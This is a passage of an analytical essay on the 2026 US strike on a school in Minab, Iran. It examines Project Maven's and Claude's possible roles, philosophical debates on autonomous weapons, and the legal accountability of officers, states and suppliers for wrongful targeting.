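| Just Security | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | Deaths at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy |
| UN mission, in YAC News | At least 156 | Mostly children |

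Global Issues puts the number of children killed at about 120. Airwars also counted at least 95 wounded. The two lowest totals are the most recent, and they are nearly the same although different investigators produced them. Both are minimums, so the higher totals could still be correct.

### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the mistake. The officials thought new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed a common kind of human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. They thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed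 the school.

They are probably right about where the error began. The building became a school before Project Maven existed, and no language model caused the DIA to leave the entry unchanged. But according to the Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. If it did this for the school, it passed on the DIA's mistake. Just Security warns that software can give an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". A former senior defence official, however, cautioned the Post against concluding that Maven was involved at all.

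The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is about software the military could have used to check its list, and doesn't address how the military used the software it had. Maven was running when the attack went ahead on 28 February.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system. It adds that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. The headline blames only the AI system, which is a stronger claim than the listed causes support.

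Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company and the reported review could both be right. If Maven displayed the school exactly as the DIA's database described it, the software would have worked as intended. Officers could still have wrongly assumed the entry had been checked because it appeared on a modern screen with coordinates and a rank, which would be automation bias or a bad procedure.

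The reported review deserves more weight than the officials' comments in March, because investigators had six more months and interviewed service members involved in the strike. But outsiders cannot tell what "reliance" means without the review's text. Officers might have skipped a check because they trusted Maven, or the reviewers might only have meant that Central Command used Maven for nearly everything.

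Even less is known about the language models. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, and the Times says it helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Like the similar claim about Grok, this is doubtful because US forces were working from a list built up over years.

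None of this shows whether Claude processed anything about the school. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If an officer asked Claude to summarize the site, Claude could have mentioned the analyst's note only if Maven had access to the tool that contained it. It is not publicly known whether that tool was one of Maven's data sources.

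| Question | Evidence anyone can examine | What unnamed officials and press accounts of the investigation add |
|---|---|---|
| What hit the school? | Videos, satellite images and fragments that point to Tomahawks | A preliminary American finding of US responsibility |
| Was the building recognisable as a school? | Fence, entrances, play area, website | An analyst flagged the changes in 2019 |
| Why was it a target? | Its past as part of the base | An outdated DIA label; one source says "factory" |
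| Who checked it? | Nothing specific to this target | Several reviews, but no correction of the database |
| Did AI contribute? | Central Command's public statements that it used AI tools in the campaign | "Unlikely" in March; reliance on Palantir's system a contributing cause in September |

### What the Pentagon has disclosed and changed

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. More than 120 days later, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. According to Airwars, by June the administration had gone no further than saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base.

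The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that on 13 July members of Congress demanded the results of the main investigation.

The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had also shrunk, from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Officials said the remaining nine could not investigate major incidents such as Minab. The cuts weakened the Pentagon's ability to learn from the strike, but current and former staff of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths.

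Some targeting experts want more automation as a remedy. Software could compare each entry in the target database with public sources such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to recheck. After the *Los Angeles Times* published its investigation, the Pentagon announced an initiative for agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Decoder considers the initiative a step in the same direction.

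A program that automatically compares the military database with public maps is well suited to catching this kind of error. It would only have to detect that a site labelled "naval facility" in the database is labelled "school" on a public map, without deciding who is an enemy. But its warning would have to reach someone who can remove the target from the list. Otherwise the warning could go unread even if it was correct, as the analyst's note did.

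Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven in its early years, puts more of the blame on a shortage of people. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

### Did speed make the mistake likelier?

The failure occurred in target development, the step in which staff confirm that a proposed target matches its database record. The record was wrong, and the later checks, whatever they were, did not correct it.

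To see how faster software might have mattered, let *N* be the number of targets attacked, *e* the share of entries on the list that are wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The expected number of attacks on wrong targets is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose 1% of entries are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. An attack on 100 targets would then hit 0.1 wrong ones on average, and an attack on 1,000 would hit one. If rushed reviewers caught only half the errors, the attack on 1,000 would hit five on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that speed can do harm both by adding targets and by weakening review.

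Maven did not cause the error in the school's entry. It may have increased *N* by letting Central Command attack more of its list on the first day, and may have lowered *c* if targets moved through the system faster than people could check them. One of the Post's sources said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war.

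There are also good reasons to doubt that speed was decisive. The school was a fixed site that the United States had years to check. American forces made a very similar error in 1999, long before Maven, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

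Faster processing could plausibly have made the failure at Minab more likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. The Pentagon's records could probably show whether it did. Speed was part of the cause if Central Command skipped vetting because it had too many targets, but it was not the main problem if analysts vetted the school with plenty of time and still missed the change. To judge Maven's role, investigators would also need to see what it displayed about the building, including the age of the image and the source of the label, and whether anyone opened the original intelligence before approving the strike.

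## Could machines choose targets better than people do?

The best case for letting machines choose targets starts from human mistakes. The planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did so without AI, and the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that their own software had identified correctly. Defenders of this case need to show only that machines choose targets better than people do, even if they don't choose them well.

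### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a longtime Georgia Tech roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that armed robots could eventually follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes a 2013 article in which Arkin wrote that engineers can design robots "without emotions that cloud their judgment". A robot won't want revenge, as a soldier might when a friend has just died.

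Fear probably causes more mistakes than anger. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has seconds to decide whether to shoot, and waiting could be fatal. A robot in the soldier's place could hold fire until the driver is clearly attacking, because waiting would risk only a machine. This works only if the army is willing to lose the robot. If it has only a few expensive robots, its commanders may want them to shoot early.

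Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against the rules of war and block any that broke them. It could block an attack on a building marked as a hospital, but not one on a school that the target database lists as part of a naval base.

Arkin's argument is most convincing for troops in close combat and less convincing for headquarters, where most algorithmic targeting takes place. As far as we know, the people who put the school in Minab on a target list, for example, were not frightened or angry at the time.

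### The soldier that critics imagine

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and overloaded with information, and Heller draws on decades of psychological research to show how these conditions distort their decisions. They cling to first impressions, look for evidence that confirms them and rely on stereotypes, and training does little to correct these habits.

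Heller also argues that people, not autonomous weapons, make the decision to kill. They determine what a weapon will attack by giving it targeting rules, which it then carries out.

Heller (2025) replies to his critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can prove that the weapon can follow the rules of war at least as well as human soldiers would. Heller thinks machines may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea in the near future, but that in close fighting in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. He promises to join the campaign to ban autonomous weapons if they turn out to be worse than soldiers.

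This test is fair and, to Heller's credit, evidence could prove him wrong, but it leaves out the number of attacks. A machine that makes fewer mistakes per attack would pass even if it made attacks so easy that the army hit more wrong targets in total. Heller calls himself a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, so the total should matter to him. He does recognise a similar danger in the objection he finds most persuasive, that governments will go to war more readily if they expect few casualties, although he adds that most modern weapons have had this effect.

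Heller's critics also argue that a weapon's test results may not hold in new conditions. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers, because no army can train them for everything. He says machines can be trained in far more situations, and that no exercise can give a recruit a realistic fear of death.

Heller is right about fear, but people adapt to some changes much better than software does. Maven's early algorithms recognised people in Afghanistan but hardly recognised anyone in the Philippine jungle, where a soldier would have recognised them easily. Newer models may perform better, but a state would have to show this under Heller's own test.

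### What should we compare?

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that soldiers are flawed, but object that Heller compares real people with machines as their makers advertise them. To support his claims about machine recognition, he cited an accuracy of 94.78% from one company's material. Another figure, "nearly 95%", came from a promotional video for a product that detects hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how often the software would be right in a war, where most of the people it scans may be unarmed and the armed ones may be hiding.

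Schwarz and Renic want to compare soldiers with autonomous violence "as it actually manifests". They cite a Bloomberg report on Maven in which users could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Users working at that pace can do little to correct the software's mistakes. In his reply, Heller accepts that companies' claims deserve suspicion, but he thinks his critics have given no good reason to expect people to improve faster than machines.

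Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the comparison of humans against machines. Most armed forces that adopt AI combine it with people, so she thinks we should ask how they combine the two and what results from each arrangement. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly says that even the most autonomous capabilities are usually human–machine teams. Heller thinks Bo overstates this, because some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly. But he agrees that teams matter, and suggests keeping people in the loop only when the machine is untrustworthy.

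The effect of human review depends largely on what the reviewers are allowed to do. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and an officer can only approve or reject them. If the officer catches half of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects a tenth of the right ones, the army attacks 86 targets, five of them wrong. If better software proposes only two wrong targets out of 100, the same officer still cuts the number of wrong attacks from two to one. The officer also rejects about ten right targets, which may matter a great deal to the army's own troops, but rejecting them does not put any civilians in danger.

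Officers are more dangerous when they can overrule a warning. If the *Vincennes* had been able to fire only when its software classified the target as hostile, the airliner would have survived. By contrast, the crew that shot down the British Tornado had a system that was wrong and too little information to reject its classification.

Both cases suggest requiring separate approval from a person and from software before an attack. If each would wrongly approve one protected site in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only one in 100. Making the mistakes independent is difficult. At Minab, an officer and a program that both relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency's label would have made the same mistake. Planners who choose a fixed building days in advance usually have time for two approvals, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not.

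### Cold-blooded killing

Arkin's argument depends on the assumption that calmer armies kill fewer people unlawfully. Renic and Schwarz found good reasons to doubt this in the history of systematic killing. Orderly organisations carried out many atrocities by sorting people into categories and processing them.

During the Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised sweeps of the countryside like a sporting shoot. He measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and his troops cleared civilians from the land. Guards in Nazi camps marked prisoners by category with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, American commanders under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, used body counts to measure progress. The practice rewarded troops for killing anyone they could call an enemy, and soldiers often treated ordinary Vietnamese clothes as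 suspicious.

Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how people lose their inhibitions about killing. In 1973 Kelman argued that this happens when an authority approves the violence, the work becomes routine and the killers stop seeing their victims as human. Renic and Schwarz do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide, but they think these weapons make all three conditions worse. People defer to software because it seems more rational than they are, each of them handles only a small part of the task, and the person targeted becomes a set of data points. This adds a historical case to Schwarz's earlier argument about operators' moral agency.

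The most recent example cited is the American drone programme. An intelligence source said that analysts came to refer to a person they were tracking as a "selector" instead of by name. Barack Obama recalled that the machinery of drone strikes had become too easy to use, and that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

These cases show that an army can be calm and still cruel. They are weaker evidence against machines, because people ran all of these systems. Renic and Schwarz also chose their examples from terrible episodes. Systematic procedures have produced lists of protected hospitals as well as body counts, and Renic and Schwarz accept that much military organisation is harmless. They don't offer a clear way to tell in advance whether the system an army is building will be harmful.

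Heller could reply that a weapon programmed to spare civilians would not have taken part in Kitchener's sweeps. But a government that wanted those sweeps would also have controlled the programming. Soldiers can sometimes resist such a government. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and Vietnamese villagers, and told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked. Human soldiers also carried out the massacre, so My Lai doesn't settle which kind of army is safer. But an army could lose the capacity for resistance like Thompson's if it replaced soldiers with machines that always did as their programmers wished.

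### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. They still object to these weapons. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never require them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky think the freedom to refrain is valuable in itself.

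One example comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't feel like it, because a man in that state seemed less like a fascist than a fellow creature.

Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's freedom to spare someone, even on a whim, whereas other critics of autonomous weapons stress compassion. They connect this freedom to human dignity, which they think requires both soldiers and their targets to be able to believe that the outcome is still open. They also worry that machines would kill more people, because armies usually attack only some of the people and objects they lawfully could. If soldiers fire on six out of every ten lawful targets and machines fire on all ten, the number of attacks rises by two-thirds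 without any violation of the law.

The worry about numbers seems stronger than the argument from dignity, because it doesn't depend on how much anyone values an open future. But it is also easier to fix, since commanders could order machines to hold fire in some cases where the law allows an attack. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that this would weaken their case, though they note that such mercy would itself be preprogrammed, and they see few signs that states plan to include it.

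The main objection to keeping soldiers in charge is that more civilians might die. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, soldiers wrongly attack civilians 50 times and spare ten enemy combatants they could have shot, while machines wrongly attack civilians 20 times and spare no combatants. An army that keeps its soldiers in charge preserves their freedom to choose and saves ten combatants, but it also wrongly attacks civilians 30 more times, which would be hard to defend to those civilians. Soldiers can also abuse their freedom, and Heller insists that anyone who counts acts of mercy must also count the times soldiers murder civilians.

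Shany and Shereshevsky partly accept this, writing that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if machines did dramatically better and considerably reduced the suffering. They think the value of choice raises the bar for using such weapons, but they don't say how far. That value could reasonably decide the matter when people and machines are about equally safe, but hardly when the machine would prevent most of the wrong attacks.

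Their argument also barely applies to current algorithmic targeting. It excludes decision-support systems because an officer who defers to software could still refuse. They consider this formal ability enough, even if the officer is under great pressure, so an officer approving 80 targets an hour would meet their standard. Yet Orwell spared the soldier because he could see him. An officer looking at coordinates and a probability is much less likely to notice a reason for mercy.

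### Software that looks for reasons not to attack

Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm researcher who commented on the Barisha strike, argues that militaries could use AI to protect civilians. For example, he says software could detect civilians, check no-strike lists (registers of protected places such as hospitals) and test planners' assumptions.

Lewis has long taken human error seriously. Renic and Schwarz cite his 2018 study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which is probably the source of Robert Work's claim that misidentification caused about half of the casualties. If that is right, perfect identification would have prevented at most about half of them, and preventing the rest would have required other measures, such as smaller bombs or a decision to wait.

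Software that flags possible mistakes in a target list can be useful even when most of its warnings are wrong. Suppose an army has 1,000 proposed targets, ten of which are mistakes. A program flags nine of those ten, along with 5% of the good targets. Only 15% of its roughly 58 warnings are right. That record would be disastrous in a system that proposed people for attack, but here a false alarm takes an analyst perhaps half an hour to check. The army could recheck every flagged target in about 29 hours of work and find nine of its ten mistakes, whereas rechecking all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours.

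Such tools can still fail. Officers who trust the software to find civilians may stop looking for them, and analysts who see too many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms. A no-strike list can also fail if its entries are wrong or missing. After Minab, some experts proposed a program to check the target database against public maps, which would be the kind of tool Lewis wants.

Commanders have little incentive to ask for software that catches targeting errors. They can count the targets they have struck, but a civilian who survives because someone cancelled an attack seldom appears in any statistics. An army that wanted these tools could require them in its contracts and measure how many deliberately planted errors the tools caught.

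### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that Anthropic refused to drop guardrails against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and that Hegseth then had the company labelled a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued.

Anthropic argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. It did not argue that weapons that do this are always wrong. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which military uses were acceptable.

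Some evidence supports Anthropic's caution. According to War on the Rocks, leading models tested on the benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite also invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94% of the time. A model that invented answers about a building it knew nothing about could get people killed. But newer models may do much better, and an autonomous drone might instead use a small vision model trained to recognise tanks, whose reliability has little to do with Claude's.

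The Pentagon's own directive already requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before fielding, so the Pentagon could fairly argue that a supplier's ban adds a second check. That argument is less reassuring because the Pentagon cut its main testing office so heavily the year before. Under Heller's test, the state has to show that a weapon is good enough, and a supplier's doubts or a government's confidence can't replace results from realistic trials.

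### Which of these arguments answer Suchman?

Suchman objects that a system can recognise its targets perfectly and still attack the wrong people if whoever defined the targets chose a bad category. Arkin doesn't address this. A robot that doesn't panic may recognise a "militant" more accurately than a person would, but this doesn't improve the definition of who counts as one.

Heller comes closest to a direct answer. He argues that the law mostly uses simple, visible categories. An army may attack a soldier in uniform whatever that soldier intends, and a soldier who wants to surrender doesn't count as surrendering until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller thinks the law works because it is so easy to apply. If he is right, software that recognises uniforms, tanks and raised hands well enough will choose mostly lawful targets.

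This is a good answer for wars between regular armies, where Suchman's argument was already weaker. It doesn't cover most of her cases, which involve people without uniforms whom an army may attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Heller concedes that some of these cases need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. He adds that people are terrible at judging what others intend. The strike in Uruzgan supports that claim, but if neither people nor machines can tell what someone intends, that is a reason to attack fewer such people.

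Heller also claims that people decide whom a weapon will kill when they write its rules. This implies that anyone investigating a wrongful death should examine who defined the target category and what evidence they had. Suchman had asked the same questions about the "ISIS pickup truck", so Heller's claim brings him closer to her position than he may have intended.

Renic and Schwarz's history supports Suchman's objection, since broad definitions of the enemy caused much of the harm in Vietnam and South Africa. Shany and Shereshevsky set the objection aside by assuming that the target is lawful. Lewis's tools address part of it. Software can detect a child or a school bus without deciding who is an enemy, and a program that challenges assumptions might expose a label that rests on one old report. But it could do little about a category that commanders chose deliberately. If they count every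 man of military age as a combatant, a warning that the men in a truck are unarmed won't stop them from treating those men as combatants.

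## Who answers for a wrong target?

If people decide whom a weapon attacks, as Heller argues, people should also answer for its wrong attacks. A court may convict the person who carried out or ordered an attack, or a commander who failed to stop a crime. A state may owe compensation, an army may discipline its own members, and the company that sold the software may be liable for a defect. Each requires different proof, so an attack can break the laws of war even if nobody has committed a crime.

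### One clinic, five kinds of accountability

Suppose the clinic that planners mistook for an enemy command post was an army depot until four years ago. A decision-support system, which its supplier advertises as 95% accurate, still lists the building as military and proposes it as a command post. A captain reviews the proposal for four minutes without opening the original records. A colonel orders the strike, which kills 30 patients and nurses. An intelligence analyst had noted the building's new use in a separate database that neither officer consulted.

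Prosecutors would first look at the captain and the colonel. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is a war crime. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike concludes that even gross negligence does not meet this standard. Both officers believed they were attacking a command post, so neither intended to attack a clinic.

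Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab findings, sets a lower threshold. It counts serious violations as war crimes if those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. (Roughly, a reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason.) The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. On this view, the colonel could be guilty if they knew that the target list was full of old entries and attacked anyway. The difference between the two thresholds may partly explain why the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, while Just Security thought a prosecution unlikely to succeed. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

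Software makes guilty knowledge harder to prove because it gives each officer an honest reason to believe the target is valid. But it can also provide that proof, for example if a log shows that the colonel opened the analyst's note before giving the order.

Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates. Prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, "should have known" is enough for military commanders. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information, but Article 28 reserves the "conscious disregard" test for civilian superiors.

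Even under the lower standard, the colonel's superiors can't be held responsible in this case, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. The captain made a mistake, and software can't commit crimes. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, have proposed a form of commander liability for what autonomous weapons do. That might solve this problem for weapons that act alone, but treating a database as a subordinate would be hard to justify.

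A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The clinic's victims would have to show that the attack was the state's act, which is easy here, and that it broke a rule. Just Security treats distinction as an objective duty, so the target must really be a military objective. The United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is one. But failing to verify the target is a separate violation. The state's own analyst had recorded the clinic, so it is much easier to argue that the state had the information than that the colonel did.

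The victims' bigger problem is usually finding a court to hear their case. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual was to blame. This would give governments a financial reason to check their software, but they would first have to agree to such a rule.

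Military discipline requires less proof than a war crimes charge. Article 92 of the American military code punishes dereliction of duty, and prosecutors need to show only that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. Just Security considers this the most realistic route to individual accountability for Minab. But it applies only to people in uniform, so a civilian analyst who left a record uncorrected would not be covered. Using software can also change what the duty is. Spending four minutes without opening the original records looks like neglect if the army's procedures require the captain to open them, but not if the procedures allow the captain to rely on the system.

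The supplier is the hardest to hold responsible, at least in American courts. Its engineers finished their work long before the attack and knew nothing about the clinic, which makes a war crime very hard to prove. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court also protected military contractors from many civil claims over design defects. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. Relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the makers of the Aegis combat system as well as the government. An appeals court rejected their claims in 1992, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people targeted by a military in combat.

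The army might do better suing the supplier over the contract. But if the contract required 95% accuracy on a test set and the software achieved it, the supplier has kept its promise, even though the test set contained no converted depots.

On the facts so far, the state has the most to answer for. A single extra fact could change that.

| If investigators also found that... | The strongest new case would be against... | Why |
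|---|---|---|
| The colonel had read the analyst's note | The colonel, for a war crime | The colonel knew the building was a clinic |
| Officers under a general had deliberately bombed other clinics, and the general had done nothing | The general, under command responsibility | Subordinates committed crimes the general should have stopped |
| Procedures required a check of the original records | The captain, for dereliction | The captain neglected a known duty |
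| The supplier knew that the software hid the age of its records and had not warned the army | The supplier, probably for breach of contract | The *Boyle* protection fails, though victims would still face the rule on combat |

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame either.

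In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. His premise was that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly, and the commander who deployed it could not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would therefore be unethical.

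The usual reply is that a commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that decision, just as someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible even if they didn't know which child it would bite. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made this case in 2013. In 2019, governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons adopted a principle that accountability cannot pass to machines.

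The reply is right that someone is to blame, but it leaves open what the commander is guilty of. The dog's owner has taken an unacceptable risk without intending a bite. If war crimes require intent and knowledge, a commander who takes that kind of risk may clearly be to blame without having committed a war crime. This gap comes from the mental element of the crime and would exist even if no machine were involved.

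Matthias and Sparrow's arguments are also much weaker for decision-support systems. The captain and the colonel both made choices, and the software predictably repeated an old record.

### Who takes the blame in practice

Madeleine Elish, whose term "moral crumple zone" Bode borrowed, worries more about who gets blamed than about whether anyone is responsible. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Many accounts of the crash blame the pilots.

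The captain in our case is likely to be treated this way. An inquiry can easily show that the captain spent four minutes on the clinic and opened no records. It is harder to find out who set that pace, which amounts to 120 targets in an eight-hour shift. The captain is still partly responsible if there was time to check and a clear reason to do so. But an inquiry that looks only at the last person to approve the target will miss the officials who failed to maintain the database.

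An army can also blame the software instead of a captain, which protects commanders from awkward questions just as well.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how much of this problem is older than algorithmic targeting. On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for about half an hour and killed 42 people. (It was a different attack from the 2009 strike on fuel trucks outside the same city.)

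US Central Command released a redacted investigation in April 2016. The crew had meant to attack a government intelligence building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized. The aircraft had taken off in a hurry, without a normal briefing and without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Its data link then failed. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved farther away, which made the targeting system less accurate. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description and picked the hospital. When the gunship moved closer again, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew relied on the description instead.

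MSF had given its coordinates to the American military beforehand and called during the attack to report what was happening. The attack continued because the message did not reach the crew in time.

The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. One officer lost a command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced a court-martial. General Joseph Votel, who announced the results, said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts and that none of those involved had known the building was a hospital.

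Votel's explanation accounts for the lack of war crimes charges, but dereliction of duty requires no intent, so it does not explain why nobody was charged at all. The commanders who reviewed the findings chose administrative penalties instead. MSF asked for an independent investigation by an international fact-finding commission, but the United States and Afghanistan did not agree to it, so it never took place. The United States offered families condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed and set aside money to rebuild the hospital.

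Nobody was prosecuted over Kunduz, even though no AI was involved, people made every important decision, and the military investigated in detail. Such outcomes therefore predate algorithms, but algorithms could make them harder to investigate. At Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they had preferred the description to the coordinates. Investigators can't question an algorithm's ranking in the same way, and they may be unable to reproduce it unless someone has saved the data and the software version that produced it.

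### How an accuracy claim can work as a legal defence

The law judges commanders by what they knew or should have known at the time. An accuracy figure is part of what they knew, so it can help defend a commander who attacked the wrong place.

The colonel could argue that it was reasonable to rely on a system that was 95% accurate in tests, and a court that took the figure at face value might agree. But the tests may have been done in another country, or the figure may be the system's overall accuracy, which can be high even when most of its flags are wrong. If the colonel saw only that figure, relying on it may have been reasonable, and whoever chose to show the colonel nothing else may be the one who acted unreasonably.

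Inflated accuracy claims can also weaken the presumption that buildings such as schools and clinics are civilian. Since 2023, under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. That information includes flags from software, and commanders who overestimate the software's accuracy may give a flag on a clinic too much weight.

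A high accuracy figure also makes each wrong attack look like an accident. Suppose 99% of the targets a command approves are lawful and it attacks 1,000 of them. Any one target is very probably lawful, but the expected number of wrong targets is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are lawful is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The commander can be sincerely surprised by each wrong attack despite having known at the start that there would be about ten.

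A prosecutor normally has to prove what someone knew about a particular attack, so this calculation would probably not convict anyone. It matters more for precautions. If a command knows that one in 100 approved targets is wrong, it knows its checks miss some mistakes and can ask which kinds of target need a second look.

Woodcock and Dorsey also see the greatest danger in the rules on precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as binding on every state. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If headquarters everywhere approve targets in four minutes, a longer check may come to seem infeasible. Woodcock and Dorsey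 fear the law will then excuse more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes because of conditions the software created.

This would be a bad reading of Article 57, which applies to planners as well as to the officer with four minutes. Planners decide how many targets the officer gets. A clinic stays in place, so waiting a day was feasible. A mobile missile launcher may leave less time, and four minutes could then be all that is feasible.

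Software can also make the duty stricter. If an army has a program that can compare every entry on a target list with public maps in seconds, it can hardly call that check impracticable. Supporters of military AI who stress how much it can verify are raising, perhaps unintentionally, the standard that courts could apply to its users.

Woodcock and Dorsey's argument about foreseeability depends on who knew what. In a Sky documentary, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst alleged that the agency's rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but that entries went years without review. The analyst also alleged that managers had heard repeated warnings and accepted the situation. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that using such data is arguably reckless, and that commanders should have known of the risk at Minab because analysts had flagged the school.

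The second conclusion is doubtful if it depends on that flag, because a commander learns nothing from a note in a disconnected tool. But a commander can foresee harm from a list that is years out of date without knowing about one school. If the former analyst is right, investigators should ask whether warnings about the whole database reached Central Command. Warnings that did would be better evidence of recklessness than the note about the school.

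### Rules and records that would let others check

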